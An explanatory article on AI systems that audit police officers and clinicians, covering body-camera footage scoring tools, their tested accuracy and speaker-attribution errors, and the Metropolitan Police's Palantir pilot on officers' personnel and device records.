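# AI Systems That Audit Human Professionals, and the Resistance They Meet

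## What it means for AI to audit a professional's conduct

An AI audit is the automated examination of records of a professional's work, such as video, clinical notes or messages, to find conduct that a human should review. Police forces, health systems, insurers and banks run AI audits on people whose judgement they depend on, such as officers, doctors and traders. The AI system that examines the records is called the monitor, and it produces flags, which are signals that a record or a person deserves a closer look. A flag differs from a finding, which is a human decision, after review, that misconduct or an error did or did not occur. AI developers run similar monitors over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction, but there is a longer record of monitoring professionals.

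### The review gap

Organisations adopt AI audit largely because they record far more of their professionals' work than anyone can check. In London, officers who wore body cameras in a year-long trial made 48,281 recordings between May 2014 and April 2015. *Police, Camera, Evidence* (Grossmith, Owens and colleagues, 2015) puts the total at 12,212 hours, about six years of full-time viewing for one person. The group was fairly small, with 814 officers assigned cameras and only 649 receiving one. Washington's police made about twenty times as many recordings, 982,264, in the second half of 2021 alone. Investigators used 10,615 of them, or 1.1%, according to the D.C. Police Complaints Board's *Leveraging Random Reviews and Body-Worn Camera Analytics to Enhance Police Training*.

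People usually watch body-camera video either because something has gone wrong, such as a complaint or a use of force, or because a supervisor has drawn it in a small random check. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal pattern in American policing. Houston's supervisors must watch two random videos per officer per month. Reviews prompted by complaints miss encounters that nobody complains about, and random checks have their own weaknesses. Chicago requires its watch lieutenants to review one recording a day. *CPDs Random Reviews of Body Worn Camera Recordings* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2023), which examined seven districts, found that lieutenants had not completed all the required reviews and that the department had no standard way of picking recordings at random. CBS News reported that some lieutenants admitted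 choosing shorter videos, or videos from officers they already thought compliant. These choices bias the sample towards the officers least likely to cause concern.

Hospitals often review only a small sample of their records. The federal agency that runs Medicare requires the University of California, San Diego health system to report on only 20 sepsis cases a month, four months after the patients have gone home, according to *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026). At Salford Royal Hospital in England, clinicians graded about 47 discharge summaries a month, at more than eight minutes each. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that was trained on those grades and then graded 107,000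 summaries in about 14 minutes. The clinicians' sample was so small that it showed a false dip in quality at the end of 2019, which disappeared when the model graded 1,000 summaries a month.

Most American police agencies have body cameras, but few use AI to review the footage. Of the 699 agencies that answered Henry and colleagues' 2025 survey, 91.6% had body cameras, 13.6% had looked into AI review software, and 20 had adopted it. Only 28% of the agencies approached replied, so the true shares could differ.

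### From record to appeal

Every AI audit follows roughly the same steps: a record, transcription or extraction, scoring, a flag, human review, a consequence, and an appeal. A single traffic stop can illustrate them all. The stop is a composite because the evidence on the separate steps comes from different cities.

When an officer pulls a driver over for a broken tail light, her body camera records the stop, and no later step in an audit can recover what the camera missed. Officers in Los Angeles typically switch the camera on as the stop begins, though coverage varies, according to *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026). *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British workshop of police, community representatives and academics. Its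 participants pointed out that cameras are sometimes off, and that the officers most in need of watching may choose when to record.

Speech-recognition software then turns the audio into text and labels each line with a speaker. (With a medical chart, the equivalent step is extracting facts, such as when a nurse started a drip.) Golazizian and colleagues had people correct the machine transcripts of about 1,000 Los Angeles stops, which a department auditing every stop could not do. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested AI systems on 27 British police recordings, and the best system overall attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Those recordings over-represent violent and high-profile incidents, so the software may well do better on a quiet roadside conversation. But if the driver swears and the transcript attributes the line to the officer, every later step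 of the audit will repeat the error.

The software then scores the text against a standard. Commercial products compute a professionalism score based on what people said in the encounter. The Los Angeles researchers used a respect rating from 1 to 5 and wrote a rubric for it. Greeting the driver, explaining the stop and making clear when the driver may leave count as respectful. Mockery and abrupt commands count against the officer, though threats or disruptions at the scene can change how a rater should judge any of this behavior. The researchers recruited raters with police experience, raters who had been arrested or imprisoned, and Los Angeles residents with neither history. A rater's group significantly predicted the rating, but age, gender and race did not. There were only 27 raters, two of them with a history of arrest or prison, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a difference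 of any size means that somebody has to choose whose idea of respect the software will reproduce, and an officer's score depends partly on that choice.

If the score falls below a cut-off that the department has chosen, the software flags the stop and puts it in a sergeant's queue for review. The clearest example of careful review comes from a trial without AI, which the Metropolitan Police in London ran on 194,989 stop and searches between 2021 and 2023. The force told supervisors to meet with the officer every month, watch the footage together and discuss the search using a template of questions. Participants in the British workshop worried that supervisors would not have enough time for review and would rely on the AI's judgement instead, in which case the review would be mostly a formality.

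There might be no consequence if the sergeant sees that the "mocking" remark was a joke the driver shared. Otherwise, the consequence might be a conversation, extra training or a misconduct investigation. The last step is the appeal, where the officer disputes the transcript, the score or the sergeant's reading of them. Mustafa and Husain argue that AI review of footage is acceptable only if people can trace each claim to the recording, see where the system fails, and contest its output. They present these as design goals and did not test whether officers or members of the public could do any of these things in practice.

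Some AI software also drafts police and hospital records, such as an officer's report based on camera audio or a summary of a patient's stay. Drafting differs from auditing because the professional checks the AI's work and signs it, instead of being checked by the AI. The typical dangers differ too. In one hospital study recounted in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management*, AI-written summaries needed fewer edits than doctors' own, but senior physicians rated them more prone to invented content. When a monitor audits a note that another AI drafted, it may flag the drafting software's mistake, and the professional's fault, if any, is having signed the note. Participants in Jorgensen and colleagues' study asked whether a force can fairly hold officers responsible for reports that AI wrote.

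### How a monitor can be wrong

A monitor can err by flagging a stop in which the officer did nothing wrong (a false positive) or by missing one in which she did something wrong (a false negative).

Four terms describe how common these errors are. The base rate is the share of records that actually contain the conduct the monitor is meant to detect. It depends on the workforce and the records, so better software does not change it. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of records without that conduct that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases.

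People often confuse specificity with precision, and the difference matters a lot to the officer. A monitor with high specificity flags only a tiny share of innocent records, but if misconduct is rare enough, most of the flags it sends the sergeant will still be false positives. A department can measure precision by reviewing every flag. To estimate sensitivity, it also needs somebody to watch a sample of the stops the monitor didn't flag.

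### Coaching, discipline and legal compliance

An organisation can use the same software to coach its professionals, to discipline them, or to show a regulator or a court that they followed the rules. In practice these purposes overlap. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the manager who reviews random police recordings sends outstanding work, useful teaching examples and evidence of serious misconduct to the same committee. The San Diego hospitals use AI to help prepare the sepsis figures they must report to the federal government, which ties payments to the results. In Boussina and colleagues' trial, AI also checked every eligible emergency case at discharge, and the physicians received an email with either congratulations or an explanation of what had fallen short.

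Some departments have rules meant to keep the purposes apart. Washington's police forbid officials to view recordings routinely or at random for the sole purpose of enforcing policy. According to Axios' *Philadelphia Police body camera footage remains largely unreviewed* (2023), Philadelphia's audits mostly check whether officers use their cameras as directed, and a supervisor needs permission and a good cause, such as a complaint or a crash, to view a particular officer's footage. The people who wrote these rules had human viewers in mind. Software that processes every recording examines all officers routinely, and whether that breaks the spirit of the Washington rule depends on what the department does with the recordings it flags. Washington's Police Complaints Board reads the rule as a limit only on enforcement, and favours AI review for training.

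People react differently to an audit depending on its purpose. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 814 Americans to imagine selling products by telephone while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. Half were told the analysis would evaluate their performance, and half that it would give them feedback to help them develop. When the purpose was evaluation, participants felt less autonomy with the algorithm than with the human. When the purpose was feedback, that gap disappeared. Intentions to quit, on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.20 for algorithmic evaluation and 4.34 for algorithmic feedback, a larger difference than any between algorithm and human. Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people can put mistaken feedback in context, whereas a mistaken evaluation continues to count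 against them.

The experiment is a limited guide to police stations and hospitals, because its participants imagined a sales job for a few minutes and had no reason to doubt the stated purpose. A serving officer has to decide whether to believe the stated purpose, knowing that a recording made for coaching will still exist if internal affairs asks for it. In Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, the criminologist Michael D. White, who is studying the audio-review product Truleo in Arizona, describes officers as interested but wary of a "gotcha" moment. Arnold Ventures funds White's study and has given money to Truleo. Most groups at the British workshop saw promise in AI review of footage, especially if it picked out good conduct as well as bad, which they thought would help officers accept it.

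The amount of error an organisation can tolerate also depends on the purpose of the audit. Hudson and colleagues argue that a model used for quality improvement need not be perfectly accurate, because its value lies in showing trends. That is reasonable for a hospital-wide chart, but it doesn't justify using the same model against a named doctor, whom a single wrong grade can harm.

### What sets professionals apart

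Much of the research on algorithmic monitoring concerns work like that in call centres and warehouses, which employers have long monitored. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) studied people who do small paid tasks online. They argue that decontextualisation, the stripping away of the circumstances in which workers acted, is a key influence on whether they comply or resist. This is likely to be a bigger problem for professionals, because a large part of their job is judging circumstances.

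Discretion is the clearest example. A police officer may let a driver off with a warning, and a doctor may depart from a protocol that would harm her patient. Some London officers told Grossmith and colleagues that the camera made them feel obliged to apply the letter of the law, to protect themselves in any later review. But in the trial's survey, officers with and without cameras reported using their discretion about equally, and no AI was scoring them. A well-made standard can leave room for judgement. The American sepsis measure calls for 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, but it accepts less if the physician documents a reason, such as heart failure. Because only documented reasons count, a doctor can fail the audit despite using good judgement, or pass it by learning what to write.

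Professionals also owe duties to people other than their employer. A doctor's notes hold a patient's secrets, and an officer's footage shows members of the public who may be in distress, so auditing the professional unavoidably means examining these people too. Many jurisdictions therefore bar police from sending footage to outside computing services, and for this reason *OmniEye* (2026), a system for analysing body-camera video, does not use cloud services. Licensed professionals can also lose more from an audit. A finding against a doctor may go to the body that licenses her and end her career, whereas a sales agent dismissed over a bad score can look for another sales job.

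Employers do not usually write a profession's standards alone. The Salford clinicians graded discharge summaries with a tool that drew on guidance from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, the joint body of Britain's specialist medical colleges, and on a workshop of hospital consultants and family doctors. Peer standards have an authority with doctors that a manager's checklist would lack, but they are also matters of judgement on which peers differ. More than twenty reviewers graded the Salford summaries, and nobody measured how often they agreed, so a doctor marked down by the model cannot tell whether she has fallen short of her profession's standard or only of some colleagues' interpretation of it.

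## How AI reviews police body-camera footage, and how accurately

Some software that scores police encounters analyses only the words people said, while other products also analyse tone of voice or the video. Researchers have tested some of these designs much more thoroughly than others.

### From audio to a professionalism score

The American company Truleo sells a well-known system that analyzes transcripts of the audio from officers' cameras. Truleo launched it as an "audio analytics" platform. After transcription, the software separates the officer's speech from everyone else's, and it can delete everything civilians say from the transcript. In Speech Technology Magazine's *Truleo Releases Responsible Transcription*, chief executive Anthony Tassone says this spares departments the work of redacting civilians' personal details.

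Language classifiers then detect events in the text, such as uses of force, pursuits and frisks, and screen it for professional and unprofessional language, according to Serrie and Daigle (2023), in *Police departments across America using AI to analyze officers' bodycam video*. According to the company's own account in Police Magazine, its professionalism model measures empathy, gratitude, formal address such as "sir" or "ma'am", questions and explanations. Commands seem to count against officers, since Tassone told ProPublica that an officer who issues one command after another is "headed down the wrong path".

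The results become performance figures, which Truleo's *California Police Departments Aim to Improve Policing with Body Camera Analytics* calls "Baseball Card Stats for Cops". Supervisors can see the analysis within minutes. They can also clip part of an encounter and send it to the officer with a compliment, which one police leader told Michigan Public (2024) he does often. His department pays $36,000 a year, and larger departments pay more. Truleo lets each department decide what to do with the reports.

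About 30 agencies used Truleo in 2024, including New York's police, who had signed up for a pilot. Axon, the dominant maker of police body cameras, also sells AI products. Techdirt criticised two of them, Draft One and Form One, in July 2026, but these draft officers' reports rather than audit officers.

### What a transcript leaves out

Software that reads only transcripts can detect a use of force only from what people say around it, such as a shouted warning or a complaint of pain. If an officer draws a gun or handcuffs somebody without speaking, the transcript won't show it. Transcripts also omit tone of voice, so a contemptuous "sir" looks the same as a courteous one.

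Removing civilians' words takes away more of the context. If an officer tells a driver four times to show his hands, the driver may have refused three times, or he may have been complying all along. Without the driver's replies, both stops could produce the same text and the same score. Keeping the replies would help only partly, because speech recognition is much less accurate for civilians than for the officer, who wears the microphone.

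A high professionalism score means only that the officer's transcribed words fit the vendor's model of professional speech, so an officer who searched a car illegally could still score high.

### Routine use before accuracy tests

Mustafa and Husain report that two American police departments routinely used a system that analyses body-camera audio, without anybody assessing its accuracy. They cite *Officer Acceptance and Use of AI-Driven Body-Worn Camera Footage Review*, a 2025 article by Michael D. White, Seth Watts, Aili Malm and Genesis Navarrete in the *American Journal of Criminal Justice*. As its title suggests, the article is about whether officers accepted and used the software. Their acceptance would not show that its scores are accurate, because officers might well accept a wrong score, particularly if the scores are usually flattering.

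Either department, or the vendor, may have run checks that Mustafa and Husain's remark does not cover because they were never published. But unpublished checks would not help an officer who wants to dispute a score, or a city council deciding whether to pay for the software. Other research on Truleo has looked at different matters. Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led a study of its effects on officers' behaviour, and *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation, recommends independent testing of vendors' claimed benefits.

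### TrustStat and the Dallas test

TrustStat, made by the American company Polis Solutions, has had more scrutiny. It rates procedural justice, or how fairly officers treat people during an encounter. In theory, people more readily accept decisions that go against them when the process is fair. TrustStat divides procedural justice into four parts: neutrality, participation (whether the officer lets the person give their side), respect, and trust (whether the officer shows concern for the person).

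*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works. One set of neural networks classifies the facial expressions of people in view and, if a customer asks, actions such as handcuffing. Another set classifies tone of voice. Language models score each speaking turn for up to 24 markers, including apologies, reassurance, reasons and questions. The software then identifies which turns belong to the officer wearing the camera. Finally, a statistical model combines picture, tone and language into a rating for each of the four parts and an overall rating.

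Body-camera video captures far more than a transcript, but the camera points away from the officer wearing it. The video shows how a member of the public reacted, and sometimes what other officers did, without showing the face of the officer under review.

The National Policing Institute, a research organisation, compared TrustStat's ratings with those of 66 people in Dallas: 30 community members, 13 police supervisors, and 23 university staff and graduate students. Each person watched the same ten recordings and rated the officer on several seven-point scales. The median total for each group fell between 90.5 and 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.49. There were no statistically significant differences among the human groups or between them and the software. Dolly and colleagues, who include several of Polis's leaders and scientists, conclude that the software's judgements are equivalent to people's.

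That conclusion is too strong. TrustStat's raw scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, so the researchers stretched them to match the range of the human scores, which makes a similar median less impressive. With only ten scores from the software, the tests also had little chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing medians cannot show whether TrustStat and people gave high marks to the same encounters.

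TrustStat and the human groups gave most recordings broadly similar average scores, but they diverged on two, one showing an intoxicated person lying on a pavement and the other a mental health crisis. For the first, TrustStat gave the officer 17.2 for participation, out of a maximum of 21, while the three human groups averaged between 11.3 and 11.5. In both recordings, the person in distress said little or nothing to the officers.

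Dolly and colleagues suggest that the software may be more sensitive than people to signs of involvement, or that people discounted those signs because of the officer's tone. A simpler explanation is that TrustStat's markers for participation include greetings and the number of questions and words, so an officer who keeps talking to somebody who cannot answer may still score well.

The ten recordings were also unusually easy to review. The researchers wanted daylight, clear voices and visible faces, with the officer and the other person ideally no more than ten feet apart. They excluded traffic stops, violence, serious injury, noisy scenes, heavy accents and speech in languages other than English. These limits protected the people in the videos and the viewers, but they left out many of the encounters a department would most want to audit.

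### The Virginia Beach replication

A second test of TrustStat used footage from an earlier experiment, in which Virginia Beach's police had randomly assigned officers either to take Polis's de-escalation course at once or to wait a year. Human coders had watched hundreds of clips and recorded specific behaviour, such as whether an officer repeated commands. *Artificial intelligence in police research*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, describes how researchers ran the same footage through TrustStat, which rated respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport but had no information about who had taken the course.

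TrustStat's ratings were loosely related to the human coding. Officers who repeated commands scored lower for respect, with a correlation of −0.38 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), which accounts for about 14% of the variation in respect scores. Human-rated empathy had a correlation of only 0.22 with respect. Several human measures were unrelated to any of TrustStat's ratings. Its clarity rating rose when officers gave more commands and fell when coders noted empathy, so a department that added the five ratings together would be combining some that move in opposite directions.

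The researchers concluded from both human coding and TrustStat that the training course improved how officers communicated, but the two methods found different improvements. Human coders found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands. TrustStat's scores did not reproduce either result, but trained officers did score higher for respect, calm and tone, which the coders had not measured.

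This reasonably supports using the software to evaluate a training course, because errors on individual clips tend to average out across a large group. That doesn't help an officer whose supervisor is looking at one bad score. Another reason for caution is that Polis made both the course and the software. The company may teach officers to talk in the way its software rewards. If so, trained officers would score higher whether or not the public noticed any improvement. When the researchers asked how TrustStat generates its scores, Polis declined to explain, citing trade secrets. The researchers recommend such tools only as a first pass, to find patterns that deserve a closer look.

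### Systems that analyse the video

Newer systems use models that process video and audio together. *OmniEye*, which researchers built with police in Rochester, New York, divides footage into 30-second windows, and a single model writes a structured description of each window into a searchable database. When an officer asks a question about the footage, an AI agent searches the database for likely windows, and the model must examine each window again before the agent can cite it. This second check can catch errors in the stored descriptions, although a model that misread a scene once may misread it again. *BodyCam-VQA* (2026) is designed to improve written captions for body-camera video by using generated probe questions.

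These tools describe and find events, and don't have to judge whether an officer was respectful. Their accuracy is easier to test because people can usually agree on whether an officer drew a gun. Two 2026 studies tested how well general video models do at this kind of task.

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton paper, introduces a test set of public footage labelled second by second. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* gives the details. The set contains 185 hours of video from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, and 33 students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed somebody, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers tested 12 AI models. The best correctly identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Even the better models struggled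 to detect a drawn weapon, which may be the most important event for a reviewer to catch.

The named models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. The researchers also didn't test the specialised products that police departments buy. They attribute the errors to models being trained mostly on clear, well-lit, staged video, whereas body-camera footage is blurred and shaky. How accurate a tool must be depends on its use. One that only suggests where to look can be useful at a lower accuracy than one whose output goes into an officer's file. Chung argued that even 95% accuracy would be too low for deployment, though the same team expects AI to cut the time needed to review footage by a factor of a hundred or more.

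Mustafa and Husain ran the second test, using more recent models on their 27 British recordings, which total 118 minutes. They asked each system to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times. Each system also had to transcribe the speech and label each speaker. They scored events by F1, which combines the share of reported events that were correct with the share of real events that the system reported, and has a maximum of 100. An event counted as correct if it had the right label and overlapped enough in time with an event on the human list. They also measured how many reported events lacked adequate support in the recording.

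| System | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Utterances with wrong speaker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

An F1 of 63.1 is worse than the 13.6% figure might suggest. Many events that the recording supported still didn't match the human list, probably because the system gave them the wrong label or time. The best system scored 68.3 on clips shorter than two minutes but 53.0 on those longer than five. On the three recordings that were mostly shouting or crowd noise, no system scored above 49.7.

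Mustafa and Husain acknowledge several weaknesses in their test. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, often after editing them, and some of the models may have encountered the footage or reports about it in training. The people who prepared the list of real events started from drafts by two other AI models, so the list may leave out events those models missed. Each system ran only once. Another AI model decided which events lacked support, and when people checked 100 of its decisions, they agreed with 96. But only 25 of those 100 events were truly unsupported, too few to estimate precisely how often the model accepts an unsupported event. The rate could plausibly be as high as one in five.

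The violent footage probably made the task harder, but familiarity with famous incidents could have made it easier. Mustafa and Husain designed the test themselves, so their own system's narrow lead over Gemini means little. Their conclusion that none of the four systems could replace a person watching the footage is safer. They recommend that people check every output against the recording before using it, and that nobody base a disciplinary finding on an output without an independent human and legal review. They did not test whether reviewers would catch the errors or how long the checking would take.

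### When the software gets the speaker wrong

In the British test, the best system got about 94% of the words right but identified the correct speaker for only 72% of the lines. Part of the gap arises because lines the system missed entirely counted as speaker errors. At that rate, a traffic stop with 60 lines of speech would have about 17 with a wrong or missing speaker.

Attributing words to the wrong speaker is a small nuisance for someone searching footage, who can play the clip and hear who is talking. It matters more when the software scores an officer, because the score depends on which words were hers. A driver's swearing can lower her score if the software attributes it to her. If it attributes her insult to the driver, her score improves and the supervisor may never hear about the insult. If the software also deletes civilians' speech, the insult disappears from the transcript too.

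Such errors are unlikely to fall equally on all officers. If they did, they would matter less, because they would partly cancel out over hundreds of stops. Dolly and colleagues note that separating speakers becomes harder with more people and more background noise. An officer who works outside nightclubs on Saturdays will have noisier, more crowded recordings than a colleague who takes burglary reports, and so probably more errors in her scores. A supervisor comparing the two could mistake a difference in audio quality for a difference in how politely they treat people.

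Dolly and colleagues say that TrustStat can give a reliable rating even if it attributes a line to the wrong speaker, because it also uses the video and audio. That may be true of one line in a long conversation, but they don't report how often the software gets the speaker wrong, and the Dallas test left out noisy and crowded scenes.

### Whose idea of respect

An AI's ratings of respect are harder to test than its detection of a drawn gun, because whether a gun was drawn is a matter of fact, while ratings of respect can only be compared with the judgments of a group of people. In a VentureBeat article, Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, questioned Truleo's promise of "human accuracy at scale" given existing doubts about the accuracy of the humans involved.

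The studies differ on how much ratings depend on who gives them. In Los Angeles, Golazizian and colleagues found that ratings differed by the rater's background, whereas the three groups in Dallas had nearly the same medians. The two results may be compatible, because the Dallas researchers compared typical scores pooled across ten fairly calm encounters, and groups with similar averages can still contain a lot of disagreement between individuals. Community members' ratings of the mental health crisis, for example, ranged widely. The Dallas volunteers were a convenience sample and the Los Angeles study had few raters, so neither study is conclusive.

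Dolly and colleagues draw on earlier research in which different groups seem to have different baseline ratings, but all tend to rate officers higher when they behave more fairly. If that is right, software can rank encounters in an order that most people would roughly accept, but people will still disagree about the cut-off for a flag. A department that trains its software on harsh raters will flag more stops than one that uses lenient raters, even if both sets of raters would put the stops in the same order.

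TrustStat's language models evaluate everyone's speech by the norms of standard American English. Its developers argue that the models cannot account for local expressions because people from the same area use them differently. The software might therefore rate an officer poorly for using residents' own slang, even if the residents respond well to it. No published test has measured how often this happens.

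None of these studies asked for the views of the people the officers dealt with. Dolly and colleagues acknowledge that an encounter that looks fair to an observer may offend the person in it. They propose surveying members of the public after encounters and comparing their answers with the software's ratings.

### Language analysis in Oakland and New York

Academic researchers have used transcripts of police stops for nearly a decade, mostly to study departments as a whole. *AI for Research*, a Stanford-affiliated team's account of its methods, reports that a 2017 study of nearly 1,000 traffic stops found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black people, even after the researchers allowed for other features of the stop. The Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt later led an analysis of nearly 600 stops in Oakland. She said in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam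 videos* (2024) that her team could predict from the officer's first 45 or so words, spoken in the first 27 seconds, whether the stop would end in a search, handcuffing or an arrest.

A police department could easily misuse the Oakland result by using the model to flag officers. The model predicts how a stop will end, and flagging officers would treat that prediction as evidence of fault. An officer who already suspects a driver of a serious crime may open the conversation differently and also be more likely to make an arrest, and both may be proper.

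The Stanford-affiliated team's work in New York was much closer to auditing. The federal court that oversees how the city's police stop and search people approved the research. Officers must have reasonable suspicion before a "Level 3" stop, but not before lower-level encounters, and they sometimes fail to document Level 3 stops. The researchers trained models on transcripts of recordings that retired judges and members of the court's monitoring team had already classified by hand. For each new transcript, the models were to estimate the probability that the encounter was a stop. University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* puts the models' accuracy at between about 72% and 91%.

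The team also tested whether the models would save reviewers time. Of the recordings that the monitors chose at random, 18.7% contained an undocumented stop, compared with 36.3% of the 300 recordings that the model ranked as most suspicious. Reviewing those 300 took a quarter of the effort and found half of the undocumented stops that the monitors eventually identified.

This is better evidence than exists for any commercial professionalism score, because the standard comes from law, experts had applied it before the software did, and the researchers reported how much their method missed. Even in this good result, nearly two-thirds of the recordings at the top of the list contained no undocumented stop, and half of the undocumented stops were further down. The list is still clearly better than chance for a monitoring team deciding what to watch next.

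## How the Metropolitan Police used AI on its officers' personnel and device records

Body-camera software examines how officers treat the public. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has also used AI to examine records of its officers' absences, shifts, complaints and use of work devices.

### Joining the records

The project began after a 2025 BBC documentary, *Undercover in the Police*, exposed serious failings in the force's culture. The Met promised to make better use of data to spot problem behaviour, and in October 2025 it began a pilot with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that first built its software for military intelligence. Palantir's Foundry platform combines records from separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together.

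The Met already held the records, but in systems that did not connect. Its deputy commissioner, Matt Jukes, wrote to London's deputy mayor for policing that the force had tried several times to join them and failed (*Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, 2026). An internal data protection impact assessment examined the pilot's risks to the people whose data it used. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot*, based on a copy of that assessment, reports plans for about 90 measures drawn from 90 data sources, covering more than 50,000 current employees and some former ones. The sources included sickness records and Centurion, a system that holds complaints, conduct allegations and grievances.

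Once the records are combined, the software can look for combinations that nobody would notice in separate databases. The Metropolitan Police gave the example of an officer who rarely comes into the workplace and has declared a second job. Professional standards staff can then check whether the officer is following the rules or needs support. Other warning signs include persistent absence, unusual overtime and repeated misuse of police systems.

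Investigators also used "lawful business monitoring", in which the force monitors the phones and computers it issues. In one case Jukes described, AI analysis of a work phone, combined with other police data, confirmed that inappropriate images involved a colleague.

Some of these records are much better evidence of misconduct than others. If an officer falsifies a roster entry to gain money or time off, the entry is part of the misconduct. Sickness and overtime are at most hints. *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (Police Professional, 2026) reports the force's claim that evidence suggested a correlation between failings in standards and high levels of sickness, absence or overtime, but the force gave no figures. Even a real correlation may be weak evidence about a particular officer, who might be absent because he is ill or working long hours because his team is short-staffed.

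### Human judgement or a risk score?

The Met says automation supports its professional standards staff and does not replace their judgement. In February 2026, Police Professional reported a more mechanical process, in which the system gave each officer a risk score and flagged those above a set threshold to professional standards. The data reportedly included changes in an officer's finances, access to files unrelated to the officer's cases, and large numbers of public complaints, whether or not the force had upheld them. The Met's statement to the magazine confirmed the pilot and referred to identifying "patterns of behaviour", but did not mention a score.

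Both accounts could be true. Software can rank officers while people decide what happens to those at the top of the list. The ranking would still matter a great deal, because it would determine who has to explain themselves and who goes unnoticed. An officer on a busy night shift may attract more complaints than a colleague in an office, and counting complaints that the force rejected would still raise his score.

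The data protection assessment's answers to screening questions confirm that the project involved AI, profiling and automated decision-making, but they don't show that software alone decided any officer's case. Computer Weekly's account mentions neither a score nor a threshold.

The assessment gives more detail on safeguards, several of which were unfinished. Controls on who could see the data were only partly in place. The force had planned but not yet introduced a log of who had viewed the data, an awkward gap in a system meant partly to catch officers who misuse police databases. It had not planned any performance tests, though that term may refer to the system's speed rather than the accuracy of its flags. The official responsible for the project acknowledged that the Met had not first tested the software on a separate system, as is usual, and accepted testing on the live system as a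 balance between speed and safety.

The Met had planned a pilot of eight to 12 weeks. Its data began flowing into Foundry on December 18, 2025, but on March 12, 2026 the assessment recorded that even a basic version was not ready to test. The force announced its first results about six weeks later, which left little time to find out how often the flags were wrong. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that her department does not review police forces' data protection assessments.

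### Notices, assessments and findings

In April 2026 the Met's professional standards staff spent a week acting on what the pilot and other technology had turned up. The force then published these figures:

| Suspected conduct | Under assessment or investigation | Given prevention notices |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system for personal or financial gain | 98 officers | About 500 |
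| Serious breaches of the office-attendance policy | 42 senior leaders | None reported |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 12 officers | 30 |
| Serious misconduct and crime | 2 officers arrested, 2 others suspended | None reported |

A few days later, The Independent's *Police federation consider legal action against Met over use of Palantir AI* (2026) put the number of arrests at three. The suspected offences included fraud, sexual assault and abuse of authority for sexual purposes. If nobody is counted twice, the figures cover nearly 700 people, or a little over 1% of the workforce.

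The force was still assessing the 98 officers and 42 senior leaders for misconduct and had not yet decided whether any of them had committed it. The senior leaders ranged from chief inspector to chief superintendent. Some apparently spent less than 40% of their working time in a Met building, although the policy for operational officers requires at least 80%. Investigators might still accept an explanation, such as work at another organisation's premises.

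A prevention notice can rest on even weaker evidence. The force requires officers to declare membership of the Freemasons, a private fraternal society, and gave notices to 30 officers for membership it described as "suspected but uncorroborated". Jukes wrote that some officers had used Met devices for activity connected with an undeclared association, so part of the evidence seems to have come from their use of phones and computers.

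Jukes also told the deputy mayor that the pilot had found 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation". He gave no breakdown of these anomalies, which could include both mistyped and fraudulent shifts. Nobody outside the force can work out the precision of the flags without knowing how many anomalies staff examined and how many they dismissed as innocent.

One officer's account suggests that some notices were mistaken. The officer, one of the roughly 500 warned over rostering, spoke anonymously to Colbert and Osborne-Crowley (2026) for *New fears over spread of Palantir’s influence*. The officer said that one of the changes behind the warning was a cancelled day of annual leave, booked for the officer's birthday and given up to sit a work exam. A basic investigation, the officer said, would have established this quickly. The account is unconfirmed, but the mistake is plausible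 because a roster can record that someone cancelled leave without recording why. If the account is accurate, the human review also failed, since somebody could have asked the officer before sending the notice.

The clearest later outcome is the dismissal of James Deller, who led the Met's volunteer force, the Special Constabulary. According to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*, Deller had used his work phone to photograph intimate images of a woman on his personal phone. The images had arrived on WhatsApp, set to disappear after one viewing. He sent the copies to his personal phone and deleted them from his work phone. The Met dismissed him in October 2026 after an accelerated misconduct hearing, and he can no longer work in policing.

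The operation led to at least one proven and serious finding, against Deller. How much the AI contributed is less clear, because investigators used device monitoring as well as Foundry, and the monitoring alone might have exposed him. His conduct dated from July and August 2025, before the Palantir contract began, so the operation covered officers' past use of their devices.

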